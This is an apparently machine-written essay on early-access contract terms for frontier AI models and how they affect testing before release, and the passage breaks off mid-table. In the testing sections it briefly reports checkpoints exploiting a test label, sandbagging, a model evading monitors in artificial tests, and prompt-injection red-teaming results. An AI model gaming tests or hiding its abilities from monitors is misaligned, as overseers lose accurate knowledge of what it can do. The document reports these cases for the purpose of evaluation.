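# Early-access and pre-release terms for frontier AI models, and their effect on testing before release

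## How a frontier model reaches the public, and who tests it on the way

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to a year behind the best. The company that trains such a model, its developer, often lets a few others use it before its public release, including selected customers, specialist testing organisations, volunteers and government bodies. These early users work under contracts that differ from the ordinary terms of sale. The clauses of these contracts, called early-access or pre-release terms, cover what the early users may try, what they may publish, and who pays if the model causes harm.

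When early users find faults, a developer can treat their findings as an addition to the tests it would have run anyway, or it can run fewer tests of its own and leave the rest to them. The question here is which of these the access terms encourage, and it involves money and law as much as engineering.

### From checkpoint to general availability

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points. The developer's staff test some of them, pick a candidate for release and continue adjusting it. Outside evaluators, which are independent organisations that test by arrangement with the developer, then get access to a candidate, usually for days or a few weeks. Early-access testers get access around the same time or a little later. They are customers, experts or volunteers who try the model on their own work and don't have to produce a formal evaluation.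 A limited preview, often under a label such as "beta", then gives more people access. At general availability, any customer can use the model on the ordinary terms.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 roughly followed this sequence. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after internal evaluations, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, its term for a model that can, among other things, find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model and its tests, Astra models had to pass an evaluation of their behaviour and then a period of restricted use before the company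 released them more widely to its own staff as coding agents. Three outside organisations also tested Astra: SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks; Irregular, which tested its offensive cyber skills; and Gray Swan, which builds automated tools for attacking AI systems.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a small group of "alpha testers" would be the first to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Two days later, Astra went to a limited set of organisations. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, as were developers who use the model through its API, the interface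 for other companies' software.

One configuration of Astra was days from full release while another, with its strongest cyber functions open, was still limited to a handful of testers. Saying that "the model has been through testing" is therefore imprecise unless the reader knows which version and configuration were tested. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change considerably in the last weeks before release, so the version evaluators examined may differ too much from the one the public gets.

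### What each group can find

Only the developer's own staff can read the records of every test on every checkpoint, so they see things that nobody else does. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. It was not told that there was always exactly one correct answer. When OpenAI's staff read the transcripts, they found that some interim checkpoints had worked this out from a label in the test's software containing "single_true". This was one reason OpenAI retired the test. An outsider with only the final scores could not have noticed the problem.

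The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, notes that biosecurity specialists can spot biological uses that could also do harm and that AI researchers would miss. Specialists can also find reasons to doubt an alarming score. In a SecureBio test of strategies for getting past biological screening, Astra produced the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both scoring criteria. SecureBio's experts then read the answer and found problems with efficiency and reliability, so it was uncertain whether the strategy would work in practice.

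Suppose a bank has early access to a model, and its engineers connect the preview version to the software that matches incoming payments to accounts. They discover that the model enters some payments twice when two files arrive out of order. No evaluator would have found this, because none has the bank's files, its twenty-year-old software or its practice of sending corrections at midnight. This is the fault that matters to the bank, although it has nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

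Ordinary users expose rare faults because they hold so many conversations with a model. If a fault occurs once in a million conversations, an evaluator who runs ten thousand has about a one per cent chance of seeing it, while a service that handles ten million a day will produce it about ten times daily. Users also report the faults they find. OpenAI measured Astra's factual accuracy on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an error, and checked whether Astra repeated that error. However, those users had already received the wrong answer, and their reports helped test a later model. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that some of the most dangerous attacks may also come to light only after release, when many different adversaries probe the system.

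The later groups work in more realistic conditions, but more people are already exposed to a fault by the time they find it, so their testing cannot fully replace that of the earlier groups.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and feedback

"Testing" covers several activities with different aims. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including things it should never do for a customer. Red-teaming deliberately tries to make a model fail or misbehave. Product feedback is customers' reports, in whatever form they choose, on whether the model does their work well.

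The tests of Astra show why the first two need different set-ups. SecureBio wanted to know the most the model could do in biology, so it ran its capability tests without the classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Gray Swan wanted to know whether an attacker could hijack the model through instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page, so it left the safeguards on. Across 1,810 attacks, Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of fifteen attempts at a given scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result can replace the other, because a model that resists hijacking may still have dangerous knowledge of viruses.

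OpenAI describes three forms of outside assessment in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In the first, independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early checkpoint. For GPT-5, these teams examined areas including long stretches of autonomous work, deception and offensive hacking.

In the second form, method review, outsiders examine the developer's tests without rerunning them. Before releasing the gpt-oss models, whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI trained them further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure to repeat this. OpenAI instead showed reviewers its approach and results over several weeks, changed parts of the procedure on their advice, and published its reasons when it rejected a recommendation. Method review takes fewer resources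 than a new evaluation, but, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, it cannot catch mistakes that only appear when somebody runs the test.

In the third form, expert probing, specialists use the model on tasks from their own field and answer structured questions about it. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, a panel of experts devised biological scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with an expert. OpenAI organises this separately from red-teaming, a term it uses for stress-testing particular safeguards. The bank's complaint about double payments fits none of the three forms because it is product feedback, which a developer receives only if the bank chooses to send it.

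### How deep the access goes

What a tester can find also depends on what the developer lets the tester touch. Four levels cover most cases.

| Access | What the tester works with | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | The model as customers get it, with filters and refusals in place | Whether a refusal conceals an ability or a lack of one |
| Interface without filters | The same model with the classifiers off | Abilities behind the model's own trained refusals |
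| Model trained without refusals ("helpful-only") | A version that answers any request, harmful ones included | Behaviour that none of the tester's prompts happens to bring out |
| Model internals | The model's internal signals and, at the deepest, custom further training | Less than at the other levels, though the security risk to the developer is greatest |

Refusals alone can distort a measurement. On a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Both scores exceed 36.4%, OpenAI's threshold for a strong human expert, so the adjustment did not change the conclusion. If the threshold had been 55%, a tester who could not make the adjustment would have wrongly placed the model below it. Testing a helpful-only version does not fully solve this problem, because that version is trained separately and may be worse at some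 tasks. On one protein task, it scored 0.35, while the ordinary Astra scored 0.40.

A second problem is that a tester who can only type prompts and read answers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, even when the model refuses nothing. The results also depend on how cleverly the tester asks. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access, and they count access to a helpful-only model as black-box too. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and some ability to train the model further. White-box access opens the model's internal workings in full. Researchers using these deeper methods on openly published models have found harmful behaviour that prompting had missed entirely. When the paper appeared in January 2026, nobody outside the developers had tried white-box testing on a closed commercial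 model.

Developers have reason to limit access, because an evaluator with enough internal information could reconstruct parts of the model's design, and a leaked helpful-only version would be very useful to criminals. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, secure premises and confidentiality agreements can manage most of these risks, and that companies could already provide grey-box access. But at the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators got only the access available to any member of the public.

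A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it replies. Reading it gives testers more access than seeing only the model's answers, but less than seeing its internals. OpenAI let several organisations read GPT-5's chain of thought so that they could catch sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. It is unclear how long this will keep working, and testers may need deeper access to later models. Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, and it underperformed undetected in artificial tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors.

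Evaluators need background information as well as time. An evaluator who does not know which tests the developer has already run may spend a short access period repeating them.

### Doing the work, paying for it, and bearing the loss

Someone has to do the work of testing, someone has to pay for it, and someone bears the loss when a fault is missed. In an ordinary factory, all three burdens might fall on the manufacturer, but in the early release of an AI model they can easily fall on different parties. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some assessors decline on principle and cover the cost of the work themselves. Whether or not they accept payment, assessors won't necessarily compensate a user whom the model later harms.

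Four kinds of contract clause determine much of the third burden. A warranty is a supplier's promise about a product's quality or fitness for a purpose. If the promise proves false, the customer may claim compensation. A warranty disclaimer withdraws such promises, often with the words "as is". An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses when a third party brings a claim. A liability cap limits how much one party can owe the other, whatever the damage, and suppliers often tie it to the fees the customer has paid.

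The invented bank shows how these terms combine. Say it pays $50,000 to use the preview model, spends $200,000 of its engineers' time on trials, and misses a fault that costs it $2 million. If the developer gave a warranty against such faults and the contract has no cap, the bank can try to recover the whole $2 million. With a cap equal to the fees, it recovers at most $50,000, or 2.5% of the damage. With a full disclaimer, it may recover nothing, to the extent the law lets suppliers exclude liability. If the bank has also agreed to indemnify the developer, it ends up paying when account holders sue the developer. Under that last contract, the bank pays for its own testing and bears the legal loss, while the developer may learn about the fault for free. The developer can still lose customers and reputation. Preview terms, which cover services labelled alpha, beta or experimental, use the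 same kinds of clauses.

### Addition or replacement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a developer's internal safety processes. Brundage and colleagues want far more outside scrutiny than exists today, but they agree that it should supplement internal practice. They also suggest it could strengthen that practice, because a developer that expects outside scrutiny may fix more problems beforehand. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found problems that developers then fixed before release.

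But the Forum's own list of uses for outside assessors includes extra capacity during busy periods of testing, which can be hard to distinguish from replacing internal testers. If a developer would otherwise have hired ten more testers of its own, the outsiders have replaced them. Whether early users add to internal testing depends on what the developer would have done without them, which nobody outside the company can observe directly. OpenAI's internal evaluations of Astra came first and slowed the release, so the outside tests look like an addition, at least by the company's own account. But Astra involved a possible catastrophe and drew close public attention. Developers are more tempted to let customers find faults like the bank's double payments, because customers are better placed to find them and, under many contracts, will pay for any they miss.

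## Why a developer tests before release, and what changes the amount

A fault that a developer misses before release may cost other people much more than it would have cost the developer to repair. But each further week of testing costs the developer money and delays sales, so at some point it stops. When it stops depends largely on how much of the harm from a missed fault it expects to pay for itself. The calculation below illustrates this with invented figures and is not a forecast for any company.

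### How many weeks are worth paying for

Suppose a finished AI model has a 20% chance of having a serious fault, which would cause $500 million of harm if the model were released to the public. Each week of testing costs the developer $5 million in work and delay. Testers try the most promising checks first, so each week removes less risk than the week before. If each week removes about 39% of the remaining risk, the chance that the fault is still there falls from 20% to 12.1% after one week, 7.4% after two and 4.5% after three.

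If the developer bears all the harm, the first week of testing costs $5 million and reduces its expected losses by $39 million. A sixth week would save it about $3.2 million, which is less than the week costs. If the developer bears 30% of the harm, and customers and third parties bear the rest, the first week saves it about $11.8 million and the third only $4.3 million, so it stops soon after the second. If it bears 10%, the first week saves it less than $4 million, so it does best by not testing at all.

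In symbols, t is the number of weeks of testing, C the cost of a week, p the chance of the fault at the start, H the harm, and s the developer's share of the loss. The speed of testing is k, and the fault survives t weeks with probability p·e^(−kt). A k of 0.5 gives the 39% above, because e^(−0.5) is about 0.61. The developer chooses t to minimise

Ct + s·p·H·e^(−kt)

Testing costs rise by C a week, while the developer's expected loss falls at a rate of k·s·p·H·e^(−kt), which shrinks as t grows. The total is lowest where the two rates are equal, and solving for t gives

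t* = (1/k)·ln(k·s·p·H/C)

If this is negative, the developer doesn't test. Otherwise, putting t* back into p·e^(−kt) gives the risk that remains at release, which is C/(k·s·H).

| Developer's share of the loss | Weeks of testing | Remaining risk | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6 | 2% | $10 million |
| 30% | 2.2 | 6.7% | $33 million |
| 10% | 0 | 20% | $100 million |

From the top row to the bottom, the developer saves $23 million in testing, and expected harm rises by $90 million, nearly all of it to other people. The length of testing depends on s and C only through their ratio, so doubling the cost of a week (C) shortens testing as much as halving the developer's share (s). A rival's imminent release can therefore shorten testing by raising C, just as a broad disclaimer can by lowering s.

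Contracts and courts determine only part of s. Customers harmed by defects may also leave, if they have another vendor to turn to. Some evidence from ordinary software suggests that other vendors matter. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared security flaws shared by different numbers of vendors. The time a vendor took to issue a patch depended both on direct rivals with the same flaw and on vendors in other markets that had it. How a developer delivers its product also matters. *Patching the Cloud*, a research note on software that vendors run online for their customers, points out that such a vendor bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run the software themselves. Most frontier models reach customers this way, which should raise s somewhat, although a vendor can still disclaim the customer's own losses.

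The exponential decline is a common assumption in research on software reliability. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013), for example, assumes that testers find bugs at a rate proportional to the number still in the code, which gives the same curve. For AI models, the assumption is more of a guess. Two weeks of attacks on a model's filters may follow the curve fairly well, but k is close to zero for a fault that nobody has thought to look for, so a longer test of the usual kind does little to find it.

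### When somebody else tests for free

If outside evaluators test the model at no cost to the developer, and their work multiplies the chance of the fault by e^(−0.5), as a week of the developer's own testing would, the developer starts from a risk of 12.1% instead of 20%. A developer that bears 30% of the loss then tests for 1.2 weeks instead of 2.2 and releases the model with the same remaining risk, 6.7%. The outside testing saves the developer $5 million and brings the release forward by a week, but the model is no safer.

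This happens because p does not appear in C/(k·s·H). The developer stops testing when another week would save it less than the week costs, and that point comes at the same level of risk no matter who did the earlier work. Even the developer's own care in training the model can leave the risk at release unchanged, if it responds to a cleaner model by testing less.

The offset is complete only if the developer has at least as much testing to cut as the outsiders add. A developer with a 10% share was doing no testing, so the outsiders lower the risk from 20% to 12.1%, and the public gets the full benefit. If outsiders did the equivalent of three weeks' work, a developer with a 30% share would stop testing entirely, and the risk would fall to 4.5%. Awkwardly, this means free testing helps most when the developer does the least testing of its own.

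Outsiders may also find faults that the developer can't. Suppose there is a separate 5% chance of a biological hazard that only a specialist would recognise. If specialists' testing multiplies that chance by e^(−0.5), it falls to about 3%. The developer's calculation about the faults it can find itself does not change, so it has no reason to test less. This is the best argument for choosing evaluators who differ from the developer's staff, stronger than the argument that outsiders add testing capacity.

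Publishing an evaluator's report can also change the result, because a customer or a court can more easily blame a developer for a fault that has been described in public. If publication raises the developer's share from 30% to 50%, the developer goes back to testing for about 2.2 weeks despite the outsiders' help, and the remaining risk falls to 4%. With a confidential report, the risk would have been 6.7%. A published report that finds nothing might instead lower the developer's share, if the developer can later cite it as proof of care.

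The effect of outside testing also depends on what the outsiders give the developer. A list of faults lowers p, but the developer can offset that by testing less. A better method of testing raises k, which does lower the remaining risk. If testing became twice as fast (k = 1), a developer with a 30% share would test for 1.8 weeks instead of 2.2, and the remaining risk would halve to 3.3%. So an evaluator who teaches the developer a new kind of attack may do more good than one who reports a dozen successful attacks of a familiar kind.

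All this assumes that the developer expects the outside testing. If it has already finished its own tests when an evaluator arrives, the outside tests add to them. But if evaluators come before every release, the developer can plan around them, and over several releases the outside tests may come to replace some of its own.

### What a small first stage does

A developer can also limit harm by releasing a model to a small group first. If harm grows in proportion to the number of users, a first stage with a tenth of the users lowers H from $500 million to $50 million, and even a developer that bears the whole loss does no testing before it. The expected harm of the stage is 20% of $50 million, or $10 million, the same as that of a full release after 4.6 weeks of testing. The developer can keep testing during the stage and decide about the remaining users when it knows more, so skipping the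 earlier tests is reasonable here. A developer that bears only 30% of the loss skips testing before any first stage with less than a third of the users, whether or not that is reasonable.

The bank's double payments from the previous section are this sort of fault, since ten banks lose roughly ten times as much as one. The harm from a model that could help somebody build a weapon does not grow in proportion to the number of users. Suppose thirty people in the whole population would use it for that purpose, and any one of them could cause the full $500 million of harm. A first stage open to a random tenth of the population has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them, so it carries nearly all the danger of a full release. A developer that bears the whole loss should then test for about 4.5 weeks beforehand. If it treats the stage as a tenth of the risk and skips the tests, it exposes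 the world to $96 million of expected harm rather than $10 million. Choosing the first users carefully helps much more in this case than limiting their number.

The economics paper *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) treats early release as a way to learn about harm. A developer may offer a model to some households, watch what happens, and then release it to everybody or withdraw it. The total harm grows in proportion to the number of users. A trial on μ users reveals useful information with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes this certain, and α, which is less than one, governs how quickly the probability rises. If μ is one hundredth of κ, the probability is 63% when α is 0.1 and 10% when α is 0.5. The paper leaves the value of α open, and nobody seems to have measured it for AI models. It surely varies with the fault, because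 almost any group of users would notice an obvious error in arithmetic, while finding a rare failure may take millions of users.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' analysis, a developer releases to everybody when the uncertainty about harm is moderate, even though a trial would be better for society. When the uncertainty is high enough that it holds a trial, it invites too many people, because it counts the information it gains but ignores most of the harm to others. A bigger early-access programme is therefore not always more cautious. The analysis leaves out testing by hired experts for simplicity, so it cannot show whether a trial with users makes a developer test less in its own laboratory.

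### Selling early and repairing later

Economists studied early release long before frontier AI. The best-known analysis, *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006), models a software firm that can release a faulty product early and pay to repair it afterwards. The firm writes one repair, called a patch, and copies it to all its customers for almost nothing, whereas a carmaker that finds a faulty brake has to repair every car. Patching therefore costs much the same for ten thousand customers as for ten million, so a larger market gives the firm more reason to release early with more bugs and patch later. In the paper's model of physical goods, market size has no effect on quality.

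They also find that a firm with a monopoly releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because a monopolist charges high prices and so sells to too few people, which gives it less reason to release early and rely on patches. Customers lose something while they wait for a useful product, even a faulty one, and the monopolist does not take all of that loss into account. So early release with known faults is not in itself a sign that a firm is behaving badly.

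A working-paper version by Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added competition. The firm whose product customers valued more released earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, and made up for it with better patches. The paper also found that a firm that can patch more can release sooner. This is relevant to incident teams at frontier labs, because being better able to fix problems after release can lead to less testing beforehand.

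Much of this carries over to AI models that the developer runs on its own computers, where it can change a filter for all its customers in an afternoon. But most of the differences count against early release. A programmer who fixes an ordinary bug often knows which lines caused it, whereas a developer that trains a model further to remove a dangerous behaviour has to test again to find out whether the behaviour has gone and whether anything else has changed. A patch also can't undo harm that has already happened, which is tolerable when a spreadsheet has crashed but not when a model has helped someone make a pathogen. And if anyone can download the model's parameters, the developer cannot make people install a fix or give back the original.

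The argument that a monopolist waits too long also concerns a trade-off between a firm and its customers, who get both the benefits and the bugs of early software. Many of the harms people fear from frontier models would fall on people who never used them, and who would benefit from early release only indirectly, if at all.

### When the developer cannot pay

A developer's limited wealth can also leave part of the loss with somebody else, lowering the developer's share, s, even without a favourable contract. If the law makes a developer responsible for the whole $500 million but it has only $150 million, it can lose no more than 30% of the harm. It then tests for 2.2 weeks, as it would if a contract had set its share at 30%.

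The problem gets worse as the possible harm grows. If H rises to $50 billion and the developer's assets stay at $150 million, the developer has no more to lose than before. It still tests for 2.2 weeks and leaves a risk of 6.7%, but the expected harm is now $3.3 billion. A developer that could pay in full would test for nearly 14 weeks and leave a risk of 0.02%. Larger companies can pay more, but some of the harms under discussion would exceed any company's assets. Insurance could cover part of the difference, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from companies' policies.

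Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles reached rather different conclusions in an earlier version of their paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In that version, a developer also chooses how novel to make its algorithm, and the harm from a more novel algorithm is more uncertain. A trial with even a tiny group reveals the harm completely. If the developer must pay for all the harm it does, it chooses the right novelty, holds trials when it should, and releases only what benefits society. If its payments cannot exceed its revenue, it chooses the wrong novelty and sometimes skips trials it should hold.

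Suppose a release would earn the developer $60 million, equal to its whole value to users, and has a 20% chance of causing $500 million in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so society would be better off without the release. But the developer can lose no more than its $60 million, so it expects to pay $12 million and keep $48 million, and it releases the product. If a trial had shown that the harm was certain, the developer would have expected to pay out everything it earned and would have had no reason to release. This limit on what it can lose distorts the developer's decision while the harm is still uncertain, which is why the 2023 version recommends compulsory trials together with liability. The combination comes close to the best result even when payments are limited, as long as a trial is short compared with the time the product will be in use. Compulsory trials alone do not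 work in this version, because a developer that pays for no harm still builds something too risky.

The 2026 version drops the choice of novelty and adds disagreement. The developer may sincerely believe that its product is safer than the regulator thinks. Liability then fails even if the developer can pay in full, because it does not expect to have to pay. The calculation at the start of this section gives a rough size for the effect. If the true chance of a fault is 20% but a developer that bears the whole loss believes it is 4%, the developer tests for 1.4 weeks instead of 4.6 and leaves a risk of 10% instead of 2%. In the paper's most extreme case, a developer that is sure there will be no harm releases whatever it has made.

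A tax set in advance according to expected harm could correct this, but the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and the developer would have reason to misreport it. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a two-stage rule. When uncertainty is high, the regulator limits the number of early users, then permits or forbids full release based on the trial's results. In their analysis, this rule achieves the best possible result without the regulator needing to know the developer's beliefs, even when the developer's payments are limited. They compare it to regulatory sandboxes, the controlled trials that more than 50 regulators now allow for new financial products.

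The result depends heavily on their using the regulator's beliefs to define the best result. If the regulator is wrong, the rule enforces its mistake. Suppose the developer is right that the chance is 4%, but the regulator makes it test for 4.6 weeks. The extra testing costs $16 million and prevents $8 million of expected harm, a waste of $8 million. If instead the developer tests for 1.4 weeks and the true chance is 20%, it saves $16 million on testing but adds $40 million of expected harm. With these figures, trusting an over-optimistic developer is the more expensive mistake, but other figures could reverse that. Their rule also depends on being able to withdraw the product. If a release is irreversible, a trial has no value in their analysis, and the regulator must allow or forbid the release based on what is already known.

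The two versions differ on whether liability or approval matters more because each leaves out the difficulty that drives the other's result. Real developers choose how ambitious a model to build and tend to think well of what they have built. It would be unwise to apply either version directly, but in both, liability isn't enough when a developer cannot pay for the harm it might do.

### The case for letting people in early

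Developers often make a serious case for releasing a product to learn about its risks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2025 that AI's risks were real but the only way to address them properly was "to ship product and learn". Evidence from ordinary software gives this argument some support. Testers often cannot reproduce a fault that a customer has found, even with the same input, because the cause lies in the customer's other programs or files. No realistic amount of laboratory testing would have replaced the automatic error reports that Microsoft received from customers. August and Niculescu cite a 2002 memo in which the company's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, wrote that these reports had helped it eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP.

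Users' reports are also most valuable when there are few users. In August and Niculescu's model, the damage to a firm's reputation at any moment is proportional to the number of bugs left and the number of people using the product, so a bug found soon after release does less damage than one that survives until millions of people have bought it. But in some of the cases they analyse, the firm does better to release later when its users report more. For simplicity, they also assume that the firm stops looking for bugs on the day of release and leaves the search to its customers, which is what a sceptic of early access fears will happen.

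Fault reports are harder to collect for AI models. A program that crashes can send a report automatically, but a model that gives a bank a plausible wrong answer sends none, because the software has not failed. Someone at the bank has to notice the error and take the time to report it. Early users of AI are still likely to find faults that no laboratory would, but fewer of those faults will reach the developer than the history of Windows and Office might suggest.

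A disclaimer can make this kind of learning affordable for a developer. Suppose a preview exposes early users to $10 million of expected losses, and what they find prevents $30 million of harm after the full release. Society gains $20 million from the preview. A developer that bears 30% of the later harm saves only $9 million by preventing it. If it had to compensate early users in full, the preview would lose it $1 million, so it would skip the preview. If a disclaimer leaves early users to bear their own losses, the developer still saves the $9 million and goes ahead.

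Yet the same figures don't justify a complete disclaimer. The developer would hold the preview even if it had to pay for almost 90% of the early users' losses, and the more of them it pays for, the more reason it has to look for faults before giving anyone access. With a full disclaimer, it would hold the same preview without that incentive. The argument for disclaimers supports limiting the developer's share of losses during a preview, but gives little reason to reduce it to zero.

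Who has agreed to bear the loss also matters. In the 2026 analysis, households that understand how a product may harm them will pay less for it, so the developer bears the expected harm through a lower price, regardless of the contract's terms. Households that overlook the danger pay the full price, and the developer releases more than it should. A bank that gets a preview at a discount and keeps it away from live payments is roughly in the first position. A bank that connects a "beta" to its customers' accounts because the demonstration went well is closer to the second, and its account holders have not agreed to bear the loss.

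## The preview clauses of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all have standard terms for business customers, with different rules for products that have not reached general availability. A bank, for example, has usually accepted these terms before it connects a beta model to its customers' accounts. The standard clauses are defaults. At OpenAI, for example, a customer's order form overrides them, so a large buyer can try to negotiate, but most small buyers will accept them as written.

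### What the clauses provide

OpenAI splits its preview terms between two documents. Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, it offers alpha, beta, preview and early-access services "as-is" for customers to test and evaluate. It gives no warranty or indemnity for them and does not promise that they will become generally available. In the May 2025 version of its main contract, the Services Agreement, OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. It also warns that they may be less reliable than its ordinary services, may change without notice, and have not had the same security measures and auditing.

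ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates a newer version of the agreement to 1 January 2026. The parts most relevant here are unchanged. ConductAtlas quotes the same refusal of liability word for word in *No liability for Beta Services* (2026), and the same exceptions to OpenAI's general liability cap in *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026).

Anthropic accepts a little liability for beta services. Its *Service Specific Terms*, in a copy from 7 November 2026, cap what a customer can recover at $1,000 or the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is lower. A customer who paid no fees in that period therefore can't recover anything.

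Google's preview terms focus on what customers may do. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025) barred customers from using previews for commercial or production (live business) purposes, and from showing the output to anyone else without Google's written permission. The version of 22 April 2026 added that customers could use previews only for evaluation and testing. These terms contain no warranty, indemnity or liability cap of their own. Customers must look for those in their main contract and in Google's separate Pre-GA (pre-general availability) Offerings Terms.

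xAI, the developer of the Grok models, goes furthest on secrecy. Under xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, in the version of April 2025, customers use beta offerings at their own risk and must treat the offerings themselves as xAI's confidential information. Separate terms govern their use, so the clause is only part of the bargain.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
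| Version | Service terms, 13 November 2026; Services Agreement, May 2025 | Copy of 7 November 2026, with no effective date | 18 September 2025, with changes in 2026 | April 2025 |
| Services covered | Anything labelled alpha, beta, preview, early access or evaluation | Pre-release, beta, preview or similar trial services | Generative AI services before general availability | Test features or products |
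| Warranty | None | None | See separate terms | None; "as is" |
| Indemnity from the developer | None | None | See separate terms | Beta clause silent; see separate terms |
| Liability cap | No liability | $1,000, or twelve months' fees if lower | See separate terms | No figure; customer's own risk |
| Permitted use | Offered for testing and evaluation; no ban on production use | "May not be suitable" for production; no ban | Evaluation and testing only, except for listed models | Customer's own business purposes |
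| Confidentiality | Ordinary rules | Ordinary rules | No disclosure of output, except for listed models | The beta offering itself is confidential |
| Feedback | OpenAI may use it freely, without payment | Anthropic may use it without obligation | No rule in these terms | xAI owns it |

The auditing sentence in OpenAI's agreement refers to independent audits of the company's security policies, procedures and controls, not to tests for dangerous abilities or wrong answers. A preview model could have gone through every safety evaluation OpenAI has and still lack the audit. A careful customer would keep sensitive data out of a preview because of this sentence, but would learn almost nothing from it about how well OpenAI had tested the model.

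Google has also used much harsher terms than these. Under Google Cloud's agreement for an early-tester programme, last modified in January 2023, customers outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland cannot recover damages, even for direct losses. Their only remedy is to leave the programme. Customers in those countries keep the liability limit in their ordinary contract. As far as the law allows, every tester must also indemnify Google against claims arising from the tester's use of the product. The agreement covers products that a customer has applied to test, and doesn't mention Google's Gemini models.

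### Feedback and secrecy

OpenAI offers beta services for testing and evaluation, but its customers don't have to test anything or report what they find. Anthropic's and xAI's standard terms don't require this either. If a customer does send a report, the developer can use it free of charge, and under xAI's terms the customer also gives up ownership of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic also limit how they use business customers' data. OpenAI promises not to use customers' inputs and outputs to improve its services unless the customers agree. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar the company from training models on this material unless customers opt in to a programme that allows it. Anthropic also reserves the right to keep and review the inputs and outputs of designated models for safety, even if it had promised a customer not to store them. Google's early testers, by contrast, must let Google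 use their data to analyse and improve the products they test.

These are sensible protections for a bank's data, but they weaken the argument that a developer learns about faults by releasing early. A developer who wrote the contract mainly to find faults would probably ask customers to record failures and report them, perhaps in return for a discount.

Secrecy can also stop customers from learning from each other. Under Google's terms of September 2025, a hospital that got dangerously wrong advice from a preview could not show it to another hospital without permission. At xAI, a customer could not properly discuss a fault with outsiders, because the whole beta offering is confidential. xAI also forbids all customers from using tools to benchmark its services, including finished ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have no special rule for previews, and their customers own the outputs, so those customers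 are freer to publish a bad answer. Details of an unannounced model could still be confidential under the ordinary rules.

### A $1 million loss

The differences are easier to see with an invented customer. A food wholesaler has paid OpenAI $200,000 over a year and lets a model place orders with its suppliers. According to the documentation, one setting makes the model ask a person before spending more than $10,000. The setting fails, and the model buys $1 million of frozen fish that the wholesaler cannot return or sell. For simplicity, assume the whole sum is direct loss. Indirect losses, such as missed profits, are harder to recover under all these contracts.

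Under OpenAI's ordinary terms, the wholesaler has a decent claim, because OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, and this one didn't. But OpenAI's total liability is capped at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event, so the wholesaler can recover at most $200,000 of its $1 million loss. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, which roughly means an extreme lack of care. If OpenAI's staff had known for weeks that the setting was broken and done nothing, the wholesaler might recover the full amount.

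If the same model had been a beta, the wholesaler would recover nothing, and gross negligence would probably not change that. OpenAI refuses liability for beta services "despite anything to the contrary in the Agreement", and the exception for gross negligence elsewhere in the agreement appears to be a contrary term of this kind. The exception also only lifts the cap on liability, so it may not help a customer whose claim the beta clause has already removed. The wholesaler could reply that the beta clause is in the section on warranties, whereas the section on liability expressly covers gross negligence. On the wording alone, OpenAI seems to have the better argument, although a court may not allow a company to exclude liability for gross negligence.

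Under Anthropic's terms, the wholesaler could claim at most $1,000 for a beta service, a thousandth of its loss. Anthropic makes no exception for gross negligence in either its beta clause or its ordinary terms. Its ordinary cap would be $200,000, the same as OpenAI's, but Anthropic provides even its finished services "as is" and does not warrant that they match their documentation. The wholesaler would therefore need another ground for its claim, such as negligence.

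| Terms | Most the wholesaler could claim | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary | $200,000 | 20% |
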